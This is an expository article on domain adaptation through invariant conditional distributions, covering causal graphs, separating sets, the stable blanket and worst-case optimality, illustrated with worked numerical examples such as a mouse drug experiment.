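# Invariant conditional distributions in domain adaptation: choosing variables, separating sets, and what happens when no invariant subset exists

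## Domains, conditional distributions and causal graphs

Domain adaptation is the problem of predicting a variable in one setting with data that come mostly from other settings. A hospital may want to use a diagnostic model fitted to another hospital's patients. A state may want to use a survey of another state's households to predict which of its own households receive food stamps. Each setting is a *domain*, with its own joint distribution of the *response* Y (the variable to predict) and the *covariates* X (the variables to predict it from). The *source domains* supply the training data, and the *target domain* is where someone needs the predictions.

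Standard statistical learning theory assumes that training and test data follow the same distribution. Without that assumption or another to replace it, a model that did well in the source domains could do arbitrarily badly in the target domain, which is why Chen and Bühlmann (2020), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, call the problem ill-posed. Every method of domain adaptation therefore assumes something about what the domains share. One such assumption is that, for some set S of covariates, the conditional distribution P(Y | X_S) is the same in all source and target domains. S is then an *invariant subset*, and the source regression of Y on X_S is also the correct regression in the target domain.

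### How two domains can differ

The joint distribution of X and Y factorises as P(X) P(Y | X) and as P(Y) P(X | Y). The two best-known assumptions in domain adaptation each hold one of the conditional factors fixed across domains.

Under *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. For example, the second hospital's patients may be older, but a patient of a given age, blood pressure and medical history runs the same risk in both hospitals. The second hospital may still need to adjust the fitted model. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) points out that fitting to finite data may favour a simple function that is accurate where the source points are dense, while the target points may lie elsewhere. Practitioners often correct for this by giving more weight to source points whose covariate values are common in the target domain.

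Under *label shift*, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia predictor trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still in use in January, when it flags 5% of them. The disease produces the same symptoms as before, but it is more common, so a patient with a cough is now much more likely to have it. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. By Bayes' rule, a coughing patient has a 0.9% chance of having pneumonia when the prevalence is 0.1%, and a 32% chance when it is 5%. Label shift therefore changes P(Y | X), which is what a predictor estimates.

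Schölkopf and colleagues tie the choice between the two assumptions to the direction of causation. They treat P(effect | cause) as a mechanism that works the same way whatever its input. Their example is gene splicing, where the basic machinery may be much the same across species although the genomes differ. If the covariates cause the response, the mechanism is P(Y | X). A change in P(X) then gives no reason to expect P(Y | X) to change, so covariate shift is the natural assumption. If the response causes the covariates, the mechanism is P(X | Y), and label shift is the natural assumption. Predicting causes from effects is common, as when a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms or a classifier recovers the digit someone intended to write from the resulting image.

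Sometimes neither assumption holds. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, note that American states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so two identical households in different states can have different chances of receiving them. This change in P(Y | X) is often called *concept shift*. According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), such changes are prevalent in tabular data, plausibly because the tables omit relevant variables.

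Reddy and colleagues consider an unobserved variable U that influences both X and Y and whose distribution differs between domains. P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) can then all change between domains. P(X, Y | U) stays the same, but this is little help because U is unobserved. In one of their simulations, Y rises with X within every domain, but a linear regression of Y on X across the pooled domains has a negative slope.

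### Covariate shift for some of the covariates

In most prediction problems, the covariates include both causes and effects of the response. A diagnostic model may use risk factors and symptoms, and in another population the symptoms may look different while the risk factors work the same way. P(Y | X) then changes because of a few covariates, but P(Y | X_S) may still be invariant for a set S that omits them. The central idea of this subject is to assume covariate shift for only a subset of the covariates. Ordinary covariate shift is the special case in which S contains all the covariates.

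The idea developed over about six years. Schölkopf and colleagues linked causal mechanisms to invariance for a single cause and a single effect with no unobserved common causes. According to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), the starting intuition was that causal mechanisms, and therefore any classifier that learns them, should be invariant, but many classifiers in use predicted causes from effects.

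In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) worked with many variables. They observed that the distribution of the response given all its direct causes stays the same under experimental interference with any variable except the response itself. Economists had known this property of structural equations since the 1940s and called it autonomy. The new idea was to reverse the argument by collecting data from several domains, finding the sets of covariates that leave the conditional distribution of the response unchanged, and inferring from those sets which variables are causes.

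*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to prediction. An invariant subset is useful for prediction whether or not its members are causes, and the best one is the one that predicts best. Looking for causes and looking for good predictors can give very different results. If all the source domains are identical, they contain no evidence about causes, so the procedure of Peters and colleagues returns the empty set, whereas that of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues keeps every covariate.

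The principle is still the usual starting point, but Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, consider it too restrictive to require a whole conditional distribution to stay fixed, particularly when the mechanism that generates the response may itself change.

### Three tasks, by the data from the target domain

In *domain generalisation*, no target data are available during training. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues separate two assumptions about this setting. The first is that P(Y | X_S) is the same in all the source domains, which makes S a *source-invariant subset* and can be tested with the source data. The second is that this invariance extends to the target domain, which no amount of source data can test. They doubt that anyone can say anything nontrivial about domain generalisation without an assumption of the second kind.

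In *unsupervised adaptation*, the covariates of the target domain are available but the responses are not. Chen and Bühlmann, like many others, use "domain adaptation" only for this task. Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017) give an example with mice in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*. Researchers have three blood measurements for untreated mice but only two of the three for mice that received a drug, and they want to predict the third. They can see from the target data how the covariates have shifted, but they cannot check directly whether P(Y | X_S) has shifted too, because every value of Y is missing.

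In *supervised adaptation*, we also have a small number of target data points with their responses. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies this task, mainly when source data are plentiful and target data scarce. We can use the labelled target points to check a candidate subset against the target domain, within the limits of a small sample. With unlimited labelled target data, adaptation would be unnecessary, since no method could beat a model fitted to the target domain alone.

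### Structural causal models and the domain variable

To determine which subsets should be invariant, one has to specify what a change of domain does to the variables, and a joint distribution does not contain that information. Schölkopf and colleagues recall the correlation between the number of storks and the human birth rate. The number of storks may well be a good predictor of births, but a politician cannot increase births by adding storks.

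A *structural causal model* contains the missing information. It has one equation for each variable,

V_j = f_j(PA_j, N_j),

where PA_j stands for the *causal parents* of V_j, meaning its direct causes among the variables in the model, and N_j is noise that stands for everything else. In the basic version the noise terms are independent of one another and no variable is, through any chain of causes, a cause of itself. An arrow from each parent to its child turns the equations into a causal graph.

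In the mouse example, let Y be the response and X_1 and X_2 the other two blood measurements. Magliacane and colleagues suppose that X_1 affects Y and Y affects X_2, so the graph is X_1 → Y → X_2. The equations are X_1 = f_1(N_1), Y = f_Y(X_1, N_Y) and X_2 = f_2(Y, N_2).

An *intervention* replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged. Some authors reserve the word for cases where an experimenter sets a variable to a chosen value. Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016), in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, use it for any external perturbation of the system, including a new function f_j or a new noise distribution. This broad sense is the useful one for domains. A new equation for X_1 changes the distribution of X_1 and usually the distributions of the variables downstream of it, but never the distribution of the parents of X_1.

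If domains differ by interventions, one model can describe them all. We add a *domain variable* E that records each data point's domain, and draw an arrow from E to every variable whose equation differs between domains. The drug in the example acts directly on X_1 and X_2, so E → X_1 and E → X_2, and the two equations become X_1 = f_1(E, N_1) and X_2 = f_2(Y, E, N_2). The distribution in domain e is then the distribution of the pooled data conditional on E = e. Mooij and colleagues built a general framework on this idea, in which the analyst pools the datasets, adds columns that describe each data point's context, and analyses all the columns together, without having to know in advance where the arrows from E go.

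P(Y | X_S) is the same in every domain exactly when Y is independent of the domain variable E given X_S. This lets us state a claim about several distributions as a claim about a single joint distribution.

The first of two assumptions usually made about the domain variable E is that it is exogenous, meaning that no variable in the system causes it or shares an unobserved cause with it. This is safe when an experimenter decides which mice get the drug, but doubtful when the domains are hospitals and the sickest patients go to a particular one. *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (2024) notes that most methods for data from several contexts assume exogeneity, explicitly or not.

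The second condition is that there is no arrow from E to Y. Magliacane and colleagues defend it for experiments that knock out single genes. A knockout acts directly only on the expression of the gene it targets, so the condition is reasonable when predicting the expression of a different gene. The condition is false for food stamps, because each state's rules act directly on the response.

Graphs must also allow for *latent confounders*, unobserved common causes of two variables. Mooij and colleagues give the example of a genetic predisposition towards violence that makes some pupils both enjoy violent computer games and behave aggressively at school. A double-headed arrow, games ↔ aggression, represents such a cause. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust, 2026) derives an invariant prediction from the common assumption that the mechanism behind the response is the same in all domains,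 but only under further restrictions, such as the absence of latent confounders. Explaining why requires reading independences off a graph.

### Reading independences off a graph

A path between two variables is any sequence of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. The variables in the middle determine whether dependence can travel along the path, and the arrows at each of them form one of three patterns.

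- A *chain*, A → B → C. Rain wets the road and a wet road lengthens braking distances; for someone who already knows how wet the road is, news of the rain adds nothing.
- A *fork*, A ← B → C. Cold weather raises both glove sales and heating bills, but among days of equal temperature glove sales are no guide to the bills.
- A *collider*, A → B ← C. A flat battery and an empty tank have nothing to do with each other, yet either will stop a car from starting, so if the car won't start and the battery is fine, an empty tank becomes more likely.

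Conditioning on the middle variable therefore blocks a chain or a fork but opens a collider. Conditioning on a descendant of the collider also opens it. A set S blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of some chain or fork on the path, or if the path has a collider and S contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants. If S blocks every path between two variables, it *d-separates* them.

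Two paths connect E and Y in the mouse example. The path E → X_1 → Y is a chain, and conditioning on X_1 blocks it. The path E → X_2 ← Y has a collider at X_2, so it is blocked unless we condition on X_2. Therefore {X_1} is a *separating set*, meaning that it d-separates the response Y from the domain variable E, but {X_1, X_2} is not.

Adding a latent confounder, X_1 ↔ Y, creates the path E → X_1 ↔ Y, on which X_1 is a collider. Conditioning on X_1 opens this path, and omitting X_1 leaves the chain open. No set of covariates separates Y from E any longer, although the equation for Y is the same in both domains.

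### The Markov property and faithfulness

d-separation is a fact about a graph and conditional independence is a fact about a distribution. Two assumptions connect them, in opposite directions.

The *Markov property* is that every d-separation in the graph is a conditional independence in the distribution. It holds for the acyclic structural causal models described above, so any set that d-separates Y from E in the graph is invariant. Equivalently, if Y and E are dependent given X_S, then S leaves some path between them open.

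*Faithfulness* is the converse, that the distribution contains no conditional independences beyond those that d-separation implies. If Y and E are independent given X_S in the data, faithfulness lets one conclude that S d-separates them in the graph. Without it, the independence might be a coincidence. For example, if a drug raises a blood measurement by one route and lowers it by exactly the same amount by another, the data would show no dependence between the drug and the measurement, despite the arrows between them. Exact cancellations are unusual, which is why Schölkopf and colleagues describe faithfulness as a genericity assumption. But if an invariance in the source domains depends on such a cancellation, there is no reason to expect it in a target domain where the two effects have different sizes.

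Even with both assumptions, independences seldom determine the whole graph. With only two variables, they cannot distinguish X → Y from X ← Y, or either of these from a latent confounder, since all three graphs imply only that X and Y are dependent. Adding a domain variable can distinguish them. Suppose that after a government bans the most violent games, pupils play less and behave less aggressively, but that among pupils who play the same amount, aggression does not depend on the ban. If the ban is exogenous and faithfulness holds, playing the games must cause aggression, with no latent confounder. A confounder would make playing time a collider, so the ban and aggression would be dependent among pupils who play the same amount.

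## How a separating set makes a conditional distribution invariant

Suppose that a set S of covariates d-separates the domain variable E from the response Y. By the Markov property, Y is then independent of E given X_S, so

P(Y | X_S = x, E = e) = P(Y | X_S = x)

for every domain e and every value x that occurs there. The left side is the conditional distribution of the response within domain e. The right side does not contain e, so this distribution is the same in every domain, and so is its mean. A regression of Y on X_S estimates exactly that mean. The source regression on S is therefore also the target regression on S, even if nobody has seen a single response from the target domain.

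Magliacane and colleagues call this a trivial observation and trace it to a 2000 textbook by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines. Researchers who want to carry the measured effect of a treatment from one population to another use a similar argument. In *External Validity* (2014), Pearl and Bareinboim represent the differences between populations in causal diagrams. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) calls a set *s-admissible* if it separates the outcome from the variables that mark those differences, once we delete the arrows into the treatment.

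Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, require only the conditional mean of Y, rather than its whole conditional distribution, to be the same in every domain. Every separating set meets this requirement, and so do some non-separating sets. An invariant mean is enough for point predictions under squared error, but a prediction interval needs the whole distribution.

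### The mouse example in numbers

If we number the downstream blood measurement X_3, as Magliacane and colleagues do, the graph of the mouse example is X_1 → Y → X_3, with arrows from the drug, E, to X_1 and X_3. Within domain e, the joint distribution factorises along the arrows:

P(x_1, y, x_3 | e) = P(x_1 | e) P(y | x_1) P(x_3 | y, e).

To predict from X_1 alone, we sum over x_3. The last factor sums to one, and dividing by P(x_1 | e) leaves P(y | x_1), which does not depend on the domain. If we condition on X_3 as well, the last factor stays:

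P(y | x_1, x_3, e) is proportional to P(y | x_1) P(x_3 | y, e).

To infer Y from X_3, one has to know how Y produces X_3, and the drug changes that.

Suppose all the noise is normal. In the source domain, X_1 has mean 0 and variance 1, Y equals X_1 plus noise of variance 1, and X_3 equals Y plus noise of variance 0.25. In the target domain, the drug raises the mean of X_1 to 2 and adds 3 to X_3. The equation for Y is the same, so the mean of Y rises from 0 to 2 and the mean of X_3 from 0 to 5.

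With unlimited source data, least squares gives a different predictor for each choice of covariates:

- With no covariates, it predicts 0, the source mean of Y. The source error is the variance of Y, which is 2.
- With X_1, it predicts X_1. Only the noise in Y remains, so the error is 1.
- With X_3, it predicts (8/9)X_3, because the covariance of Y and X_3 is 2 and the variance of X_3 is 2.25. The error is 2 − 2²/2.25 = 0.22.
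- With both, it predicts 0.2X_1 + 0.8X_3. As a guide to Y, X_3 has a quarter of the error variance of X_1 and gets four times the weight. The error is 0.20.

The drug shifts the means but does not change the slopes or the noise. Each predictor's target error is therefore its source error plus the square of the difference between its average prediction and the average response in the target domain, which is 2. The predictor that uses X_3 alone predicts (8/9) × 5 = 4.44 on average, so its error is 0.22 + 2.44² = 6.20. The predictor that uses both covariates predicts 4.4 on average, so its error is 0.20 + 2.4² = 5.96. With no covariates the error is 2 + 2² = 6, and with X_1 alone it is still 1.

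If we choose the covariates that minimize the source error, we use both, and the error is thirty times as large in the target domain. Using X_3 alone is almost as good in the source domain, but in the target domain it does worse than using no covariates.

### Transfer bias and incomplete information bias

The best possible predictor in the target domain is the target regression on all the covariates. Magliacane and colleagues split the gap between this ideal and a source regression on S into two parts:

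(target regression on all covariates) − (source regression on S)
= [(target regression on S) − (source regression on S)]
+ [(target regression on all covariates) − (target regression on S)].

The first bracket is the *transfer bias*, the error from using a source regression when the target regression on the same covariates differs. The second is the *incomplete information bias*, the accuracy lost by predicting from S instead of from all the covariates. Both are functions of the covariates, so they can differ from mouse to mouse.

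In the example, the correct target regression on both covariates is 0.2X_1 + 0.8(X_3 − 3). The source regression on the same covariates omits the correction for the drug, so its transfer bias is −2.4 for every mouse. It has no incomplete information bias. The regression on X_1 has no transfer bias, but its incomplete information bias is 0.8(X_3 − 3 − X_1), which averages zero and has a mean square of 0.80.

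The product of the two biases averages to zero over the target domain, so the mean squared error there is the sum of the biases' mean squares and the 0.20 that remains even for the ideal predictor.

| Covariates | Source error | Target error | Ideal predictor | Incomplete information | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 6 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 4.00 |
| X_1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| X_3 | 0.22 | 6.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 5.98 |
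| X_1 and X_3 | 0.20 | 5.96 | 0.20 | 0 | 5.76 |

A separating set removes the transfer bias, but leaving out covariates can cause a larger error. Magliacane and colleagues concede that for some problems it is better to ignore the transfer bias and use every covariate. Suppose the drug adds c to X_3 instead of 3. The regression on both covariates then has a target error of 0.20 + 0.64c², which is below 1 when |c| is less than about 1.1. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) found the same pattern in a simulation in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*. The predictor that used an unstable relation did better in domains close to the training domain, but rapidly got worse outside that range. The case for a separating set is strongest when the shift may be large or its size is unknown, because the error from transfer bias has no upper limit.

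### What invariance leaves open

Separation makes P(Y | X_S) the same across domains, but P(X_S) can still differ. In the example, half of the target mice have an X_1 above 2, but only 2.3% of the source mice do. The remaining problem is ordinary covariate shift on S, so Rojas-Carulla and colleagues treat invariance as a building block to combine with any method for covariate shift.

Whether the remaining shift does any harm depends largely on whether the model family contains the true conditional distribution. If it does, then for a large class of problems no algorithm can improve on plain maximum likelihood on the source data by more than a constant factor, as *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves. If it does not, the best fit for the source domain can be drastically different from the best fit for the target domain, as *When is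 Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes.

Suppose Y is X_1² plus noise of variance 1, and we fit a straight line. P(Y | X_1) is still invariant, but the best line is flat in the source domain and has a slope of 4 in the target domain. In the target domain, the source line has a mean squared error of 35, compared with 3 for the best line. Giving more weight to source mice with a high X_1 would help, if there are enough of them.

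If a value of X_S never occurs in the source domains, the source data contain no information about the response at that value. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, notes that invariance is meaningful only where the domains' supports (the sets of values that can occur) overlap. *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) lists separation and sufficient overlap as distinct requirements for carrying a treatment effect to another population. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues assume that the regression is linear instead of assuming overlap, which allows them to extrapolate.

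Even when the conditional distribution is invariant, a predictor can be more accurate in one domain than in another. The mean squared error of the source regression on a separating set is the conditional variance of Y given X_S, averaged over the domain's distribution of X_S, and this distribution may shift. For example, let Y = X_1 N_Y, with X_1 and N_Y distributed as before. The correct prediction is 0 in both domains, but the error is the mean of X_1², which is 1 in the source domain and 5 in the target domain. Magliacane and colleagues state that the error is the same in both domains, which is wrong as a general claim. They mention covariate shift in a footnote, but as a complication of finite samples, and the counterexample holds with unlimited data.

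The two errors are equal if the conditional variance is the same for every value of X_S. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues assume this by requiring noise that is independent of X_S and has the same distribution in every domain. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove the equality for linear Gaussian models, which is why X_1 alone has an error of 1 in both domains of the mouse example. With a yes-or-no response, the errors will usually differ, because the conditional variance is p(1 − p), and p, the probability of a yes, depends on the covariates. But if we have the covariates of the target domain and the supports overlap, we can still estimate the target error by reweighting the squared errors of the source points.

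### Which sets are invariant

The causal parents of Y form an invariant set if E does not act on Y and there are no latent variables. Once we fix the parents at a value x, the response is f_Y(x, N_Y), and neither the function nor the distribution of the noise depends on the domain. Peters and colleagues note that the domains may even differ in the arrows among the covariates, as long as the equation for Y stays the same. They also warn that indirect causes, or only some of the direct ones, may not form an invariant set. In the mouse example, the empty set omits the parent X_1, and the mean of Y moves from 0 to 2.

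Some latent variables do not break invariance. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) considers an unobserved mediator H, as in X_1 → H → Y. If we leave H out of the graph, X_1 becomes a parent of Y, and P(Y | X_1) is invariant as long as no domain acts on H. A latent cause of Y that does not influence the observed parents is also harmless, because it only adds to the noise.

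The harmful kind is the latent confounder X_1 ↔ Y, which leaves Y without a separating set. To see what it does to the regression, suppose that H affects both X_1 and Y:

X_1 = μ + H + N_1, Y = X_1 + H + N_Y,

where H and N_1 have mean 0 and variance 0.5 each, and μ is 0 in the source domain and 2 in the target domain. The best guess of H from X_1 is 0.5(X_1 − μ). The regression of Y on X_1 is therefore 1.5X_1 in the source domain and 1.5X_1 − 1 in the target domain. Borriero and colleagues use the term *weak invariance* for what survives: the function and the noise distribution are fixed, but the noise now depends on the parents. The path E → X_1 ↔ Y is an *inducing path*, the name for a path that no set of observed variables can block.

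Without latent variables, we can add any non-descendants of Y to its parents without changing the conditional distribution, because Y is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. With latent variables, adding a non-descendant may make the conditional distribution differ between domains. For example, unrecorded smoking is a latent cause of both lung disease and stained teeth. Stained teeth are not an effect of lung disease, but if dentists in one region whiten more teeth than dentists in another, conditioning on stained teeth opens a path from the region to the disease.

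### Patel's characterisation

Every set that contains all the parents of Y and no descendant of Y is therefore invariant, if E does not act on Y and there are no latent variables. Patel proves that these are the only invariant sets if the domains meet two conditions:

- *Descendant activation*: for every set S that contains a descendant of Y, P(Y | X_S) differs between at least two domains.
- *Parent activation*: for every set S that omits a parent of Y, P(Y | X_S) differs between at least two domains.

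The proof takes a few lines, since the conditions directly exclude all the other sets. The theorem gives a clear picture of the family of invariant sets. With ten covariates, three of them parents and three descendants, each of the remaining four can be included or left out, so there are 16 invariant sets. The set of parents is the smallest of these and also their intersection. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) uses a similar pair of conditions, plus a third that forbids spurious predictors from exactly compensating for omitted ones. Patel does not need the third, because parent activation covers every set that omits a parent, whatever else the set contains.

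The 16 sets are invariant however the domains differ, so if a condition fails, the family can only gain sets. The mouse example shows both ways this happens.

If the drug acts on X_1 but not on X_3, descendant activation fails. The family then contains {X_1, X_3} as well as {X_1}, and the error of {X_1, X_3} is 0.20 in both domains. This helps prediction, since effects of the response are often its best predictors. The *stable blanket* of Pfister and colleagues therefore keeps the children of Y that are not shifted in any domain.

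If the drug acts on X_3 but not on X_1, parent activation fails. The empty set is then invariant as well as {X_1}, because the distribution of Y no longer changes. The same happens in a toy model by Pfister and colleagues, where the domains shift only the effects of the response. The intersection of the invariant sets is empty, so it identifies no causes, but predicting from X_1 gives an error of 1, compared with 2 for the empty set.

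Patel also offers simpler conditions meant to guarantee the two activations. For descendants, some domain should change an equation on a directed path from Y to each of them. For parents, some domain should shift the distribution of each parent given the others, without the effects cancelling. The effects can cancel even in ordinary models. For example, if Y levels off at high values, a large shift in one parent can push Y onto the flat part, where shifts in the other parents no longer show.

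Even if the distribution of every parent of Y shifts, an invariant set need not contain all the parents. In the graph E → A → X_1 → Y, the distribution of the only parent, X_1, shifts, but {A} is invariant because it blocks the path from E to Y. Under faithfulness, an arrow from E to every parent would guarantee that every invariant set contains all the parents, because the path from E through a parent to Y stays open unless the set contains that parent.

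Patel's simulations agree with the theorem. In eight random models with eight covariates each, a test for invariance accepted between 92% and 100% of the sets consisting of the parents and one other non-descendant. With 1,000 data points, it rejected every proper subset of the parents and every descendant on its own. Acceptance alone is weak evidence of invariance, since a test can also accept a set because there is too little data, and Patel's calibration study found large errors in some of the obvious tests.

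In another experiment, with 1,000 covariates and four parents, Patel weakened parent activation step by step and measured the overlap, from 0 to 1, between the true parents and the intersection of all accepted sets. The overlap was 0.41 when every domain except the unperturbed baseline shifted every parent, 0.15 when each parent shifted in only one domain, and 0.03 when no parent ever shifted. Patel ran no matching experiment for descendant activation, because the simulated domains always perturbed the children of Y.

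That untested failure is the more dangerous one for prediction if it occurs only among the source domains. Suppose several laboratories supply source data, their mice differ in X_1, and none of the laboratories intervenes on X_3. The set {X_1, X_3} is then source-invariant and has the lowest error, 0.20. If the target drug adds 3 to X_3, the error rises to 5.96.

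## Which invariant subset predicts best

If one invariant subset contains another, the larger one predicts at least as well in every domain, because the source regression on either set is correct everywhere and the correct regression on more covariates never has a larger error. We therefore want an invariant subset that is as large as possible. Merging smaller invariant subsets may not produce one, because the union of two separating sets may not be a separating set, as Pfister and colleagues note. But if there are no latent variables and E does not act on Y, the graph has a largest separating set, and under faithfulness it contains every invariant subset.

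### The stable blanket

If E acts on a child of the response, conditioning on that child or any of its descendants opens a path between E and Y. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, call all such covariates the *forbidden descendants* of Y. The other covariates together form the largest separating set, but many of them may add nothing to the prediction. The stable blanket is the smallest subset of them that carries all their information about Y. We can find it in three steps:

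1. Find the children of Y on which E acts.
2. Remove these children and all their descendants.
3. From the rest, keep the parents of Y, its remaining children, and the other parents of those children.

We can add a second effect of the response to the mouse example: X_2, which equals Y plus noise of variance 1 and which the drug does not affect. Step 1 finds X_3, step 2 removes it, and step 3 keeps the parent X_1 and the child X_2. The best prediction from these two is their average, because each differs from Y by independent noise of variance 1. In both domains, the error falls from 1 with X_1 alone to 0.5 with the two together. Using X_3 as well would lower the source error to 0.17 but raise the target error to 4.17.

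The other parents of the remaining children are necessary because a child is a collider between its parents. Suppose that X_2 also has a parent X_4 with variance 1, so that X_2 = Y + X_4 + noise, and that the target domain raises the mean of X_4 by 3. Conditioning on X_2 without X_4 opens the path E → X_4 → X_2 ← Y. The regression on X_1 and X_2 has an error of 0.67 in the source domain and 1.67 in the target domain, where using X_1 alone gives a smaller error. Adding X_4 blocks the path and brings the error back to 0.5 in both domains.

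The stable blanket always includes the parents of Y and is always a subset of Y's *Markov blanket*, which consists of the parents, the children and the children's other parents. The Markov blanket is the smallest set that carries all the information about Y within a single domain. Pfister and colleagues point out that the stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket if the domains do not differ, and only the parents if E acts on every covariate. For the second result, it is enough that E acts on every child of Y.

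Pfister and colleagues also say that no separating set can contain a member of the Markov blanket that the stable blanket leaves out. This is true of the forbidden descendants but not of a covariate that belongs to the Markov blanket only as a parent of a shifted child. If X_4 were a parent of X_3 instead of X_2, {X_1, X_4} would still separate Y from E, although X_4 would not help predict Y without X_3.

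Step 1 requires knowing where the target domain differs from the source domains. Kostin and colleagues give the example of doctors who want to predict skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone. One group of symptoms looks different there, and nobody knows whether a second group does too. The candidates are then the causes alone and the causes with the second group of symptoms. In the mouse example, the cautious choice of X_1 alone gives an error of 1, while using both variables gives 0.5 if X_2 is unshifted. If the target domain adds c to X_2, the error from using both is 0.5 + c²/4, which is below 1 as long as |c| is less than 1.41.

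When the source domains differ strongly from one another, ordinary regression on the pooled source data comes close to regression on the stable blanket. Pfister and colleagues prove for linear models that the coefficients of all covariates outside the stable blanket go to zero as the variance of the shifts grows. In their toy model, Y is X_1 plus noise, and a shifted child equals Y plus noise plus a shift that averages zero across the source domains and has variance V. If both noise terms have variance 1, the pooled coefficient of the child is 1/(2 + V). In a target domain with shift c, the pooled regression therefore predicts better than regression on X_1 alone whenever c² is below 2 + 2V. When V is large, this means the stable blanket predicts better only if the target shift is more than about 1.4 times the typical source shift.

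### Best in every domain among the permitted predictors

Pfister and colleagues proved that, among invariant subsets, the stable blanket has the lowest error averaged over domains. Kühne and colleagues proved the stronger result that, among all predictors that do not use the forbidden descendants, the regression on the stable blanket has the lowest error in every domain.

In every domain, the other permitted covariates add no information about Y once the stable blanket is known. The ideal regression on all the permitted covariates is therefore the regression on the stable blanket, which is the same across domains. This holds for shifts of any size and for squared error, log loss and any other loss that the conditional mean minimises. Since the parents are permitted covariates, the stable blanket predicts at least as well as the parents in every domain.

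Leaving out the forbidden descendants can still make predictions less accurate for some people. Kühne and colleagues describe American firms that, for a fee, add a borrower to a stranger's well-kept credit card account, which improves the borrower's credit record but not the chance of repayment. In 2007 the credit-scoring company FICO announced that its next model would exclude such accounts, though the company later only reduced their weight. Excluding them would have left overall accuracy about the same but significantly reduced it for applicants with at most two accounts of their own.

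The borrowers react to the scoring model, so the choice of predictor affects which domain occurs. Kühne and colleagues study this as a game in which a leader publishes a predictor and a follower then intervenes on some covariates. The stable blanket still does at least as well as the parents if the follower wants to maximise the leader's error, or wants a high (or low) prediction at the least cost. For other goals the parents can do better, even though the stable blanket is at least as good in every domain.

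In their example, the follower chooses between two domains, and X_1 records the choice. Y is 1 with probability 1/2 in domain 0 and 1/3 in domain 1. A child X_2 equals Y in domain 1 and is always 0 in domain 0. Predicting from the parent X_1 gives a squared error of 1/4 in domain 0 and 2/9 in domain 1. Predicting from the stable blanket {X_1, X_2} gives 1/4 in domain 0 and 0 in domain 1. If the follower wants the average squared prediction to be small, it chooses domain 1 when the leader predicts from the parent, and the leader's error is 2/9. When the leader predicts from the stable blanket, the follower chooses domain 0, so the leader's error is 1/4 even though this predictor is perfect in domain 1.

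All these results concern the true conditional mean. A predictor fitted to finite data fits poorly in some regions, and a follower can push the covariates there. In nonlinear simulations by Kühne and colleagues, the error of the stable-blanket predictor rose slightly as they allowed larger interventions, and the rise was smaller with more training data.

### Worst-case optimality

A predictor that uses the forbidden descendants may do better than an invariant predictor in some domains and worse in others. One way to compare the two is by each one's largest error over all the domains that might occur.

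Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved the first theorem of this kind. For any invariant subset S, they considered all distributions that share P(Y | X_S), subject to a technical condition on densities. They showed that the regression on S has the smallest worst-case squared error among all continuous functions of all the covariates. To prove this, they start from any distribution in the class and construct a second one, also in the class, in which X_S and Y have the same joint distribution but the other covariates are independent noise. No function has a smaller error than the regression on S under the second distribution, and the regression has the same error under both. Every other function's worst-case error is therefore at least as large as the regression's.

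The theorem does not rank invariant subsets, because the class of distributions over which S is optimal depends on S. In the mouse example, {X_1} is optimal, with a worst-case error of 1, over a class that includes distributions in which X_2 is pure noise, although the drug never acts on X_2. {X_1, X_2} is optimal over a different class, with a worst-case error of 0.5. These results give no reason to prefer either set. Whenever the empty set is invariant, it is also optimal under the theorem.

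Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare average errors in a simpler model. The response Y has one effect, Z = γY + noise, and each domain has its own randomly drawn γ. If γ averages zero, the invariant predictor, which ignores Z, does at least as well on average in a new domain as a regression on all covariates in the pooled source data. If γ has a nonzero mean, Z helps predict Y in a typical domain, and the invariant predictor is guaranteed a lower average error only if γ varies enough.

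Kühne and colleagues show that, for a fixed set of possible domains, no predictor has a smaller worst-case error than the stable blanket if the domains include sufficiently strong interventions. Sufficiently strong means that for every possible domain there is another in which the stable blanket has the same distribution, but the forbidden descendants contain no information about Y beyond that in the other covariates. No predictor can beat the stable blanket in that second domain, and the stable blanket's error there is the same as in the first.

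A more concrete pair of conditions also suffices:

- For every domain, there is another in which pure noise replaces all the shifted children of Y and every other equation stays the same.
- Any child of Y that lies downstream of a shifted child is itself shifted.

The conclusion can fail without strong interventions, even in the mouse example. If we know that the drug shifts X_3 by less than 0.87 in either direction, the regression on X_1, X_2 and X_3 has a smaller worst-case error than the stable blanket.

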